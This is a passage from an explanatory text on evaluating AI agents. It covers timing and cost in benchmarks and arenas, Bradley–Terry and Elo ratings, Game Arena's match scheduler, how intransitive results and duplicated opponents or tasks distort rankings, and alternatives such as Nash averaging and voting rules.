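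Wall-clock time, the actual time a run takes, is hard to reproduce because it depends on the provider's hardware, how many other customers are using it, and limits on how many requests one customer may send. HAL's software spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours. But so many simultaneous requests can exceed the providers' limits and cause delays that an ordinary user would not experience, so Kapoor and colleagues do not treat their timings as representative. They also found that some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice, and that resellers could offer the same model at different levels of numerical precision, so a later test may differ in accuracy as well as speed.

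Step counts are easier to reproduce than wall-clock time, but they are a poor substitute for it. One long step can take more time than five short ones, and an agent that calls several tools at once does the same work in less time. A useful latency report includes the wall-clock time along with the steps, tokens, provider, date and number of simultaneous runs.

### When time enters the score

On most fixed benchmarks, the environment pauses while the agent generates its next action, so a slow agent scores no worse unless it exceeds the overall time limit. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with apps for email, messaging, taxis and other services. In this benchmark, the phone's clock keeps running while the model generates text, and new messages can arrive in the meantime.

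One group of Gaia2 scenarios tests timing directly. In one scenario, the agent must ask colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The verifier checks whether the agent took the right actions within the permitted time. Gaia2 is still a fixed benchmark because its events follow a script and do not respond strategically to the agent.

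The researchers ran these scenarios twice, once normally and once in an "instant" mode in which generating text took no simulated time. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0% normally and 34.4% in instant mode. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 evidently could do many of the tasks, but not in time. More reasoning made this worse:

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Tasks with many actions, no special time pressure | Timed tasks |
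|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 (high) still had the best overall score, 42.1%, because timed tasks were only one of seven equally weighted groups. Using its instant-mode result for that group would have raised its overall score to about 47%.

These models are from 2025, and faster ones may do much better. Froger and colleagues kept outages and request limits from distorting the results by pausing the simulation during each response and then moving its clock forward by the generation time. But a provider's normal speed still affects the scores, so faster hardware could raise a model's score without any change to the model. Including that speed is reasonable if the aim is to test the service a user would get, but it makes Gaia2's timed scores less suitable for comparing models over several years.

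The scaffold also limits what the timed tasks can show, because it allowed only one tool call per step and some scenarios require several actions almost at once. In a separate comparison, allowing parallel calls saved time and tokens but did not raise scores.

### Time as a rule of the game

In a competitive arena, a time limit is part of the game. A chess player whose clock runs out normally loses, however good the position, and a player who thinks quickly early on has more time for difficult moves later. An agent can also gain by being faster than its rivals. If a seller accepts the first good offer, a fast buyer can close the deal before a slower one has finished reading the advertisement. In Gaia2, by contrast, no other agent gains when a slow agent misses a deadline.

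Organisers must therefore decide whether speed is part of the skill they want to measure. If it is, they should also count the provider's delays, as a customer would experience them. If they want to compare the quality of decisions, they can stop the clock while a model responds, or limit its tokens instead of its seconds. A token limit is easier to reproduce, but it favours models that need few tokens over models that generate them quickly. StarSkirmish's one-hour limit rewards speed indirectly, because a faster model has time for more rounds of testing and repairing its bot.

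### What it costs to run each test

For a fixed benchmark, the bill is roughly

agents × tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt.

For an arena in which every agent plays every other (a round-robin), it is

n(n − 1)/2 × games per pair × cost per game,

where n is the number of agents and the cost of a game includes both sides. Doubling the number of agents from 39 to 78 doubles the benchmark's bill. In the arena, it raises the number of pairs from 741 to 3,003, about four times as many.

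*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Game Arena, which had tested 39 models in ten games by November 2026. Its 147,015 episodes cost $1.438 million at the providers' list prices. Playing every scheduled pair up to its limit would have cost $3.807 million, but the organisers used a scheduler that requests fewer games between models whose relative ranking is already clear.

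Dividing these totals gives an average of $1.84 per HAL run and $9.78 per Game Arena episode, but the two figures are not directly comparable because an episode involves at least two agents and Game Arena's models are mostly newer. Costs also vary widely within each test. The average HAL evaluation cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, and Ndzomga reports that a single SWE-bench task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and scaffold. In Game Arena, a negotiation cost about 56 cents and a poker episode about $35, because each poker episode lasts 100 hands. Poker accounted for a fifth of the episodes and 72.5% of the spending. Without it, the average episode cost $3.38.

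It is more practical to compare the cost of adding one more agent. Running an agent once on seven of HAL's benchmarks, with nearly 1,000 tasks in all, costs a median of about $800 by Ndzomga's figures. When 16 models joined Game Arena, each played about 5,100 games, and the total cost was $639,100, or about $40,000 per model. Adding one model therefore cost about as much as the whole of HAL. Much of this cost came from the number of games and the choice of poker, and a smaller arena could be far cheaper. But whoever runs an arena must always pay for the opponents' tokens as well as the new agent's.

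### Cost and strength in Game Arena

To draw a Pareto frontier for Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues needed one cost figure per model across ten very different games. A plain average would mostly reflect the games with the most expensive turns. They therefore divide a model's cost per turn in each game by the average for all models in that game, and combine the ratios with a geometric mean:

I(m) = exp[(1/|G|) × Σ ln(C(m,g) / C̄(g))], summed over all games g in G,

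where C(m,g) is the cost per turn of model m in game g, C̄(g) is the average over models, and |G| is the number of games. An index of 2 means that a model typically costs twice the average. A model that costs twice the average in one game and half in another gets an index of 1, whereas an ordinary mean of the two ratios would be 1.25. For display, the researchers multiply the index by 7.94 cents, the average cost of a turn across the games.

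Strength is an Elo rating based on all the games, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Six of the 39 models are on the frontier:

| Model | Elo rating | Adjusted cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 27.74¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 7.24¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 2.40¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 211 | 1.04¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119 | 0.23¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 0.13¢ |

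Carbon costs nearly four times as much per turn as Argon, and its 63-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 59% against Argon. Each model has played thousands of games, enough that the 95% intervals of neighbouring models on this frontier do not overlap. Most steps on HAL's frontiers, by contrast, are within the statistical uncertainty.

None of the six models on the frontier has results in poker, the game that dominates Game Arena's spending, so both their ratings and their costs come from the other nine games. An average over games can also hide an expensive model's poor results in one of them. In Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game of claiming squares, Gemini 4 Carbon used more tokens and cost more per turn than any other model, and finished last of 39.

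## How match results become ratings

Gemini 4 Carbon's first place overall and last place in Dots and Boxes both come from ratings calculated with the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also uses.

### From strengths to win probabilities

The model gives each player i a positive strength γ(i) and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = γ(i) / (γ(i) + γ(j)).

A player three times as strong as its opponent has odds of three to one, or a 75% chance of winning. The odds multiply from one pair to the next, so if A has odds of two to one against B, and B has three to one against C, A must have six to one against C, or about an 86% chance of winning. Real agents don't always follow this rule, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

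The Elo scale replaces each strength with its logarithm:

R(i) = 400 × log₁₀ γ(i).

Ratios of strengths then become differences between ratings, and the first formula turns into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(i) − R(j))/400)).

For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 64%. A 400-point lead gives 1/1.1, or about 91%.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change the predictions, so each leaderboard has its own reference point. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates chatbots, centres its scale on 1500, while Game Arena's tables for single games put the weakest model at 0. Comparing a rating of 1400 on one scale with a rating of 400 on the other therefore doesn't show which model is better.

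### Why arenas fit all the games at once

If A wins 30 of 40 games against B, the best estimate of its odds is three to one, which is a lead of 191 points. With more players, no set of strengths will usually match every pair's record exactly. The standard solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Game Arena finds them by starting with equal strengths and repeating the step

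new γ(i) = W(i) / Σ [N(i,j) / (γ(i) + γ(j))], summed over all opponents j,

where W(i) is the number of games i has won and N(i,j) the number it has played against j. In the example with two players, the first step gives A a strength of 30/(40/2) = 1.5 and B a strength of 10/(40/2) = 0.5, which is already the right ratio. A player that has won every game has no finite best strength, so many arenas add a small penalty that pulls extreme strengths towards the average.

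Chess federations instead update ratings after each game:

new R = old R + K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each update is a small step towards the maximum-likelihood solution, with K as the size of the step. The outcome depends on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1516 and then falls to 1498.5, because losing as the favourite costs it more than the earlier win earned. If B wins first, A finishes at 1501.5. A batch fit, which uses all the games together, rates the two players equally in both cases.

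Elo updates ratings after each game, which gives recent games more weight. This makes sense for people, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so its early games are as informative as its late ones. Arena used Elo when it launched in 2023, and the ratings varied considerably. That December, it switched to a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once, since it had the whole voting history and most models were static. It also began rating two versions of GPT-4 separately. They were rated 1201 and 1152, although a change in Arena's users between the two periods may explain part of the gap. The assumption that a model is static can still fail if a provider replaces the model without notice.

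### Draws, teams and games with many players

Arena and Game Arena both count a draw as half a win for each side, so a rating difference predicts an expected score rather than strictly a chance of winning. In Game Arena's Coin Game, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each won 7 of their 40 matches and drew the other 26. This record has the same effect on the ratings as 20 wins each with no draws. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model add a parameter for how often draws happen, which would distinguish the two records.

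A game with many players produces an order of finish instead of one winner and one loser. For *SocialGym* (2026), He, Zhou and Sap ran ten models through 22 social games, some with up to six players. In free-for-all games, they compared the scores of every pair of players and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, so a five-player game produced ten results. This is simple, but the ten results are not independent, because one lucky card can give a player four wins at once. The researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling the comparisons instead of whole games, so the margins are probably too narrow for the larger games.

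The Plackett–Luce model uses the order of finish directly. It picks the winner with probability proportional to strength, then picks second place in the same way from the players who remain, and so on. Players with strengths of 3, 2 and 1 finish in that order with probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one in three. With two players, the model is identical to Bradley–Terry.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online video games, also handles teams. It describes each player's skill with a bell curve, whose centre is the best estimate and whose width is the uncertainty. A player's performance in a game is its skill plus random variation, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. After each match, TrueSkill shifts the centres to fit the result better and usually narrows the curves. Because it rates players individually, it suits players who keep changing teams, but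 like Elo it normally processes matches one at a time.

None of these methods removes the effect of unequal roles. In Resistance, a game in which hidden spies sabotage a team's missions, He and colleagues rated each side separately. A single rating would not have shown the gap between GPT-5-mini's 1296 on the Resistance side, the best of all ten models, and its middling 1076 as a spy.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in Werewolf, where eight players have four kinds of role. The paper first calculates each model's win rate in each role, then uses game theory to find a mix of roles and opponents that gives more weight to roles where the models clearly differ. Elo and OpenSkill, a relative of TrueSkill, put the eight models in the same order, but the game-theoretic ratings separated the leaders better. Part of that improvement results from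 the method's design, because it favors the roles that separate models most.

### Taking luck out of a match

The player who moves first has an advantage in many games. In Game Arena's Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. If one of two equal models always moved first, it would appear to lead by about 82 rating points. Organisers avoid this by having each model in a pair move first equally often. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave each pair 40 games, with each model playing White in 20.

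In poker, swapping seats is not enough, because one player may simply receive better cards. Game Arena therefore shuffles the decks for 100 hands in advance and has each pair play them twice, exchanging the seats and cards the second time. Write s for A's advantage in skill, L for the luck of its cards, and e₁ and e₂ for the remaining luck in each run. A's two results are then

s + L + e₁ and s − L + e₂,

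and their average is s + (e₁ + e₂)/2. The luck of the cards cancels.

In practice the luck cancels only partly, since the same cards are worth different amounts after different bets. The models also see the earlier hands of an episode and adapt to their opponent, so the two runs diverge. In the larger Game Arena data, Plomecka and colleagues found that taking the pairing into account narrowed the margins of error by 10% in poker and 12% in bargaining. Getting the same precision from ordinary matches would take about 23% and 28% more of them, respectively. The swap is worthwhile because it requires no extra matches, but most of the luck remains.

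### How many games are enough

As with a benchmark attempted once, the 95% margin of error for a win rate p over n independent games is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest at p = 0.5, where a margin of two percentage points requires n = (1.96/0.02)² × 0.25 = 2,401 games. A margin of one point requires four times as many, or 9,604.

Near an even score, two percentage points correspond to about 14 Elo points. After 40 games between two models, the margin of error is 15.5 percentage points, or roughly 110 Elo points, in either direction. Forty games can therefore be enough to identify a much stronger model, but not to rank two similar ones. Ratings calculated from all the models' games are more precise because they also use indirect evidence. If A and B have both played C many times, those games help to place A relative to B.

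Games with more luck need more matches because luck moves the better player's win rate towards 50%, leaving a smaller lead to detect. If a player wins 75% of the time, about 15 games are enough to bring the margin of error down to the size of the player's lead over 50%. If the player wins 55% of the time, it takes about 385 games.

The second reason applies when the score is an amount, such as money won, rather than a win or a loss. A few very large pots can then outweigh hundreds of ordinary hands. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tournament, each of ten models played 180,000 hands. The winner, GPT-5.2, gained 47 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a 95% interval from 40 to 54. That interval implies that results typically varied by about 150 big blinds from one 100-hand episode to the next, three times GPT-5.2's average gain. Cutting the margin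 of error from seven big blinds to two would take about 12 times as many hands, or 2.2 million per model.

### How Game Arena chooses its matches

With 39 models and ten games, Game Arena has far too many combinations to play thousands of matches for each. According to Plomecka and colleagues, a scheduler decides which pairs of models need more matches. It runs about every four minutes and handles each game separately.

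The scheduler first fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished matches. For each pair that has met, it then calculates

q = Φ(|d| / s),

where d is the estimated difference in strength, s is the standard error of that difference, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If the two models look equal, q is 0.5. If the difference is 2.05 times its standard error, q is 0.98. Roughly speaking, q is the scheduler's confidence that it has the two models in the right order.

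Each pair starts with a planned number of matches, T, for each seating order. T is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and bargaining, and 100 in poker. The organisers chose these numbers for practical reasons, not from a calculation of the precision they needed. Once q passes 0.95, the scheduler reduces the plan to

T × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05,

and rounds down. At q = 0.98, x is 0.6 and 1 − 0.6³ is 0.784, so 78 of 100 planned matches remain. If the pair has already played 60, the scheduler requests 18 more, and if it has played 78 or more, none. The cube makes the rule cautious at first: it keeps 99 matches at q = 0.96 and 93 at 0.97, but only 48 at 0.99. If later results reduce q, matches can resume. When only one half of a swapped pair has taken place, the scheduler still asks for the other half.

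The scheduler checks q so often that a lucky streak has many chances to push it past 0.95, so q is not a reliable probability. Plomecka and colleagues use it only to allocate matches. In their simulations, 99.87% of the pairs with q above 0.95 were in the right order. But they generated the simulated results from the Bradley–Terry model itself, and real games may not follow that model as closely.

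The scheduler ran 61.7% fewer episodes than the 384,200 needed to play every scheduled pair to its limit. Pairs rated within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their maximum episodes, and pairs rated at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

Part of this saving came from a counting error. In two of the games, Coin Game and Word Association, each side consists of two copies of one model. The scheduler compared each copy with both opponents and recorded four results for every match, so the calculated confidence rose too fast and the scheduler stopped too early. The saving in the other eight games, which the error didn't affect, was 61.9%. For all ten games, Plomecka and colleagues estimate a corrected saving of 58.9%, with a lower bound of 53.3%. The leaderboard counts each team match once.

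A better test of the scheduler requires results from the matches it would have skipped. Plomecka and colleagues had such results from an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models played a full round-robin of 6,120 games. They ran the scheduler on the recorded games 200 times, changing the order of each pair's games, and compared it with spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs.

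| Agreement with the full chess tournament | Scheduler | Games spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Games used, on average | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Replays with the same top five | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical error in a rating | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

With 76% fewer matches, the scheduler ordered, on average, fewer than two of the 153 pairs of models differently from the full tournament. It was better at ranking the models than at estimating the rating gaps between them. It also put the tournament's runner-up first in 77.5% of the replays, compared with 47.0% when matches were spread evenly. This may not be a mistake, because the top two were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, with a margin of error of more than 60 points either way. Nobody has made the same check for the other nine games.

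### The November 2026 leaderboard

To combine the ten games, Plomecka and colleagues reduce every episode to a win, draw or loss. In poker, this limits how much a few huge pots count, but it also discards the size of the victory. They weight each result by 1/N, where N is the number of results in that game, so that every game has the same total weight. Without this step, poker's 29,932 episodes would count for more than three times as much as chess's 8,838. They then fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the weighted results to produce the ratings.

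The margins of error come from a bootstrap. The researchers randomly resample the real matches, allowing repeats but keeping the same number of matches for each pair, seating order and game, and then refit the ratings. They do this 500 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ratings.

| Model | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 |
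| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272–285 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 266 | 259–273 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 242–254 |

Carbon is clearly first on these matches, and GPT-6 Astra is clearly fourth. The order of Argon and Fable 5.2 is undecided, since their five-point difference predicts a score of only 50.7% for Argon and their intervals overlap heavily. The order of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol is also undecided. Across the whole list, the data separate 693 of the 741 possible pairs but only 11 of the 38 pairs with adjacent ranks, so a model's exact rank often means little.

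The intervals account only for chance in the match results, not for the choice of games or the method of combining results. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other methods, and each reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models. Carbon, Argon and Fable 5.2 stayed in the top four under all six, but one method moved GPT-5.5 ahead of Astra. Leaving out any single game did not change which four models ranked highest. But the top three have never played poker in Game Arena, and Astra has the highest rating of the 28 models that have.

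An overall rating also can't predict the result in a particular game. If A scores 99% against B in one game and 50% in another, its lead is 798 points in the first and zero in the second. Over equal numbers of matches in each, it scores 74.5%, so its overall lead is 186 points. This helps explain why the chess ratings run from 0 to 1648, while the overall ratings span only 346 points.

The overall rating also depends on which matches the scheduler requests. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and re-entering it as a newcomer. The simulated scheduler stopped lopsided pairings after about two matches, whereas the real one had run about seven, so close contests made up more of the newcomer's record. As a result, each of the top three models finished 61 to 71 points below its published rating. That shift is about as large as Carbon's lead over Argon and several times the published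 margins of error. The order of the leaders is therefore more reliable than the gaps between their ratings.

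## Why a rating depends on the opponents

The mix of opponents can change both the gaps between ratings and who comes first. This happens most easily when results are intransitive, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### One copy changes the ranking

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. In a round-robin, each agent wins one of its two matches. Then somebody enters an exact copy of B, and the organisers count a match between the two copies as half a win for each.

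| Agent | Average before | Wins after the copy enters | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| B (each copy) | 50% | 1.5 of 3 | 50% |
| C | 50% | 1 of 3 | 33% |

A now leads only because B, the agent it beats, appears twice. If B appeared nine times, A would average 90% and C 10%.

Bradley–Terry ratings have the same weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the fitted ratings make each agent's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so in a round-robin, who beat whom doesn't affect the ratings. A fit to the four agents above puts A 183 Elo points ahead of C and so predicts that A will score 74% against C, which it has never beaten.

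If all results followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, adding copies of an agent would change the average scores but not the ratings. But results can depart from the model even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* describes three agents in a clear order, where A scores 55% against B, B scores 52% against C, and A scores 90% against C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results predicts that A scores 78% against C. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the many close games against B outweigh the one-sided games between A and C.

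Cycles also occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues used published results for seven versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. Two of the AlphaGo versions, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which proposes moves), formed a cycle with Zen.

| Pairing | Actual score of the first program | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
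|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension that gives each agent two coordinates, x and y, as well as a rating r. It predicts the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that i beats j as

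r(i) − r(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j),

with the ratings in suitable units. If three equally rated agents sit at equal distances around a circle, the extra terms favour A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. With two more numbers per program, a closer fit was to be expected. The extension is useful for predicting matches, but it doesn't settle how to rank the agents, and copies can still distort it.

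### Duplicated tasks

Duplicated tasks can change a fixed benchmark's ranking in the same way. Suppose a benchmark has 50 coding tasks and 50 research tasks. Agent X solves 80% of the coding tasks and 40% of the research tasks, while Agent Y solves 50% and 70%, so both score 60%. If the maintainers add 50 more coding tasks that test nothing new, X rises to 67% and Y falls to 57%.

Maintainers can remove obvious copies of a task. It is much harder to notice that two hundred tasks with different wording and subjects all depend on one skill, and often this only becomes clear after many agents have taken the test.

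### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to make copies harmless. It replaces the plain average over opponents with a weighted one, and finds the weights by solving an imaginary game. Two players each pick an agent, or a mix of agents with chosen probabilities. The first player receives the log-odds of its agent beating the other's,

L(i,j) = ln[P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)],

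and the second player loses the same amount. L is zero for an even match and 4.6 for a 99% chance of winning. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice. In this game that means a mix of agents that no agent beats on average. Where several mixes qualify, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly (the maximum-entropy equilibrium). The rating of agent i is then

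n(i) = Σ w(j) × L(i,j), summed over all agents j,

where w(j) is the weight of agent j in the mix.

To apply this to the rock-paper-scissors example, we can assume the favourite wins 99% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 4.6, because a certain win would have infinite log-odds. With three agents, each has a weight of 1/3, and A's rating is 4.6/3 − 4.6/3 = 0. After the copy of B is added, A and C keep their weights of 1/3, and the two copies of B get 1/6 each. A's rating is then 4.6/6 + 4.6/6 − 4.6/3 = 0. The other ratings are also 0 in both cases, so adding the copy doesn't change any agent's rating.

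If one agent has better than even odds against every other, it gets all the weight. The other agents' ratings are then their log-odds against that agent, and adding any number of weak entrants doesn't change them.

A benchmark can be treated as a game in which one player picks agents and the other picks the tasks on which those agents do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting a human player as one of the agents. The human tied for first. They concluded that programs had only seemed better than people because the collection had too many games that suited the programs.

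### Tasks that lose their weight

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because every agent with any weight in the equilibrium has the same rating, so ties at the top are common. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* repeated the exercise with eight programs and again 54 Atari games. Four programs tied for first, and their ratings depended on only four games. Adding a human player and a program that pressed buttons at random produced a different four-way tie, also based on four games, only one of which had counted before.

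The paper found the same problem with AgentBench, a set of eight environments for language-model agents. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, 13.5% on household tasks and none on the other six. Web shopping was the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and under these weights it tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. That tie is of little use to someone who wants an agent for all eight kinds of work. The weights reflect the tasks an adversary would choose, which may be very different from the tasks a user needs done. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and note that the method takes control away from the user.

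The ratings can also jump after a small change in results. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, the three form a cycle and all tie at 0. If A has the slightest edge, it beats both others and takes all the weight, and B's rating drops to −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of winning against A. With real results, a few games between A and C could decide which of these rankings gets published.

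### Developers who chase a rating

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at what redundancy might do to the models themselves. In their simulation, a model is a list of skill levels and a prompt is a set of weights on those skills. Model i's lead over model j on prompt k is

Σ p(k,s) × (m(i,s) − m(j,s)), summed over all skills s,

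where p(k,s) is the weight of skill s in the prompt and m(i,s) is the model's level in it. At each step, a developer adds a new model designed to have the highest rating so far.

Under Elo, a developer gains most from improving the skill with the greatest weight in the average prompt. If coding has a weight of 40% and writing and mathematics have 30% each, a unit of improvement in coding adds 0.4 to the model's average lead, against 0.3 for the others, so improving coding always helps most. Over 32 trials, successive models increasingly specialised in the skills that happened to be most common in the starting prompts. This specialisation got worse when each step also added a new prompt, chosen from 64 candidates because it produced the widest gaps between models. The models already differed most in the favoured skill, so the new prompts tested that skill again.

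When the developers instead maximised a rating that, like Nash averaging, uses weights from an equilibrium, they worked on different skills in turn. Once the leading models are all good at one skill, prompts that test it no longer separate them, and the weight shifts to other prompts.

This mechanism is plausible, but the simulation can't show how strong it is in practice. The simulated developers care only about the rating, while real developers also have customers who complain when a model gets worse at something. The simulation also assumes that all skills are equally hard to improve.

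### Equilibrium ratings

Balduzzi and colleagues' method works only for two players with opposed interests. For chatbots, Liu and colleagues use a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. The king gains when a judge prefers its model's answer, and the rebel gains when the judge prefers the rebel's. The prompt player gains the size of the difference between the two answers' ratings, whichever wins, so it looks for prompts that separate strong models. A penalty discourages the rebel from choosing the same model as the king.

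A model's rating is the change in the king's payoff if the king switches to that model while the other players keep their equilibrium choices. The best possible rating is therefore 0, and a negative rating means switching would lower the king's payoff.

Games like this can have many equilibria. For example, it is stable for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right. Choosing the most evenly spread mix no longer solves the problem, because copies of a choice add to its weight. With one A and nine copies of B, an even spread gives B 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how similarly two choices perform and treat near-identical ones as a single choice.

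They tested the method on 17 chatbots and 500 prompts, then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its Elo rank fell sharply once they had added 250, while it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so it may have ranked first partly because of a bias toward its own answers, but that bias doesn't explain why its rank fell only under Elo. A more serious problem is that two reasonable definitions of equilibrium gave different results at the top, with one separating the three leading models and the other leaving them tied.

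*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rate strategies without choosing an equilibrium. The method calculates how much each player could gain by switching to each strategy, and finds the joint mix of strategies that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. This fixes the ratings of the strategies whose gains can't be reduced below that minimum, and the method repeats the calculation for the rest. Several mixes may satisfy the procedure, but they all give the same ratings. An exact copy of a strategy gets the same rating as the original and doesn't change any other strategy's rating, however many players there are.

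Both methods produce numbers that are hard to use. Elo has other faults, but a 100-point lead predicts a score of 64%. A deviation rating of −0.2 is the expected loss from replacing a strategy within one particular equilibrium, and few leaderboard readers would know how to use it.

### Tasks as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. If one agent ranks above every other agent on more tasks than it ranks below it, the agent is a Condorcet winner, and several voting rules guarantee it first place. When there is a cycle, no such winner exists. The paper favours a rule called maximal lotteries, which starts from the margins

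M(x,y) = tasks that rank x above y − tasks that rank y above x

and finds a mix of agents that no other mix beats on these margins. This is again a Nash equilibrium, but of a game between agents, so no adversary chooses the tasks. In rock-paper-scissors it gives each agent a third. Removing the winners and repeating the calculation sorts the rest into levels. On the Atari games, all nine voting rules in the study put the same program, Rainbow, first.

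Rankings need no common scale, so a lap time and a game score can count equally. But they don't record the size of a win, so an agent can rank above its rival by leading narrowly on three tasks even if it fails badly on two others. Even so, on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, three of the rules made significantly fewer errors than Elo in predicting the order in which people finished, though another rule made more.

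Maximal lotteries and two of the other rules protect against copies of agents but deliberately give copies of tasks their full weight. Liu and colleagues consider this insufficient for a site where anyone can submit prompts. The disagreement is over how to interpret repeated prompts. They may show what users need, as when a thousand people ask for help with spreadsheets, and a rating that discards the repetition is then less useful to those users. They may also be manipulation by one person who submits the same prompt a thousand times. The results table looks the same in both cases, so no formula applied to it can distinguish them. Organisers have to find out where the prompts came from, and then a plain average with published weights may serve users better than an equilibrium.

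### Chips and matches in Game Arena's poker

Game Arena's poker tournament shows how much a language model's rating depends on its opponents. Ten models played in 45 pairs, with 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 in all. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the models by big blinds won per 100 hands.

| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 |
| o3 | +29.7 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 |
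| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 |

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against all nine opponents. Grok 4 came third although it had a winning record against only three. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result of the tournament. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high place to large wins like this one.

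Each model can win only what other models lose, and GPT-5 mini's losses amount to about two-thirds of what the six profitable models gained. If the organisers had left GPT-5 mini out, every other model's average would have changed by an amount that depended on how well that model exploited this weak player.

GPT-5 mini nevertheless beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches and Gemini 3 Flash in 55%. The models' playing styles may explain why. GPT-5 mini raised on 98% of the hands where it could open the betting, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to 44% of such raises, so GPT-5 mini could win many small pots uncontested. The same habit probably lost chips against a more aggressive opponent like Grok 4, which re-raised 57% of the time in that position.

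These upsets do not form a cycle. GPT-5 mini lost to all seven models other than the two Geminis, so a cycle that includes its win over Gemini 3 Pro would require a Gemini model to have beaten one of those seven. The win rates that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues discuss also fit a strict ranking with both Geminis below GPT-5 mini.

Small samples can also create cycles by chance. In Game Arena's 31,472 games of Werewolf, the eight models formed no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles on average. A cycle in a small tournament is therefore weak evidence that the agents' strengths are intransitive.

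### Fixed reference opponents

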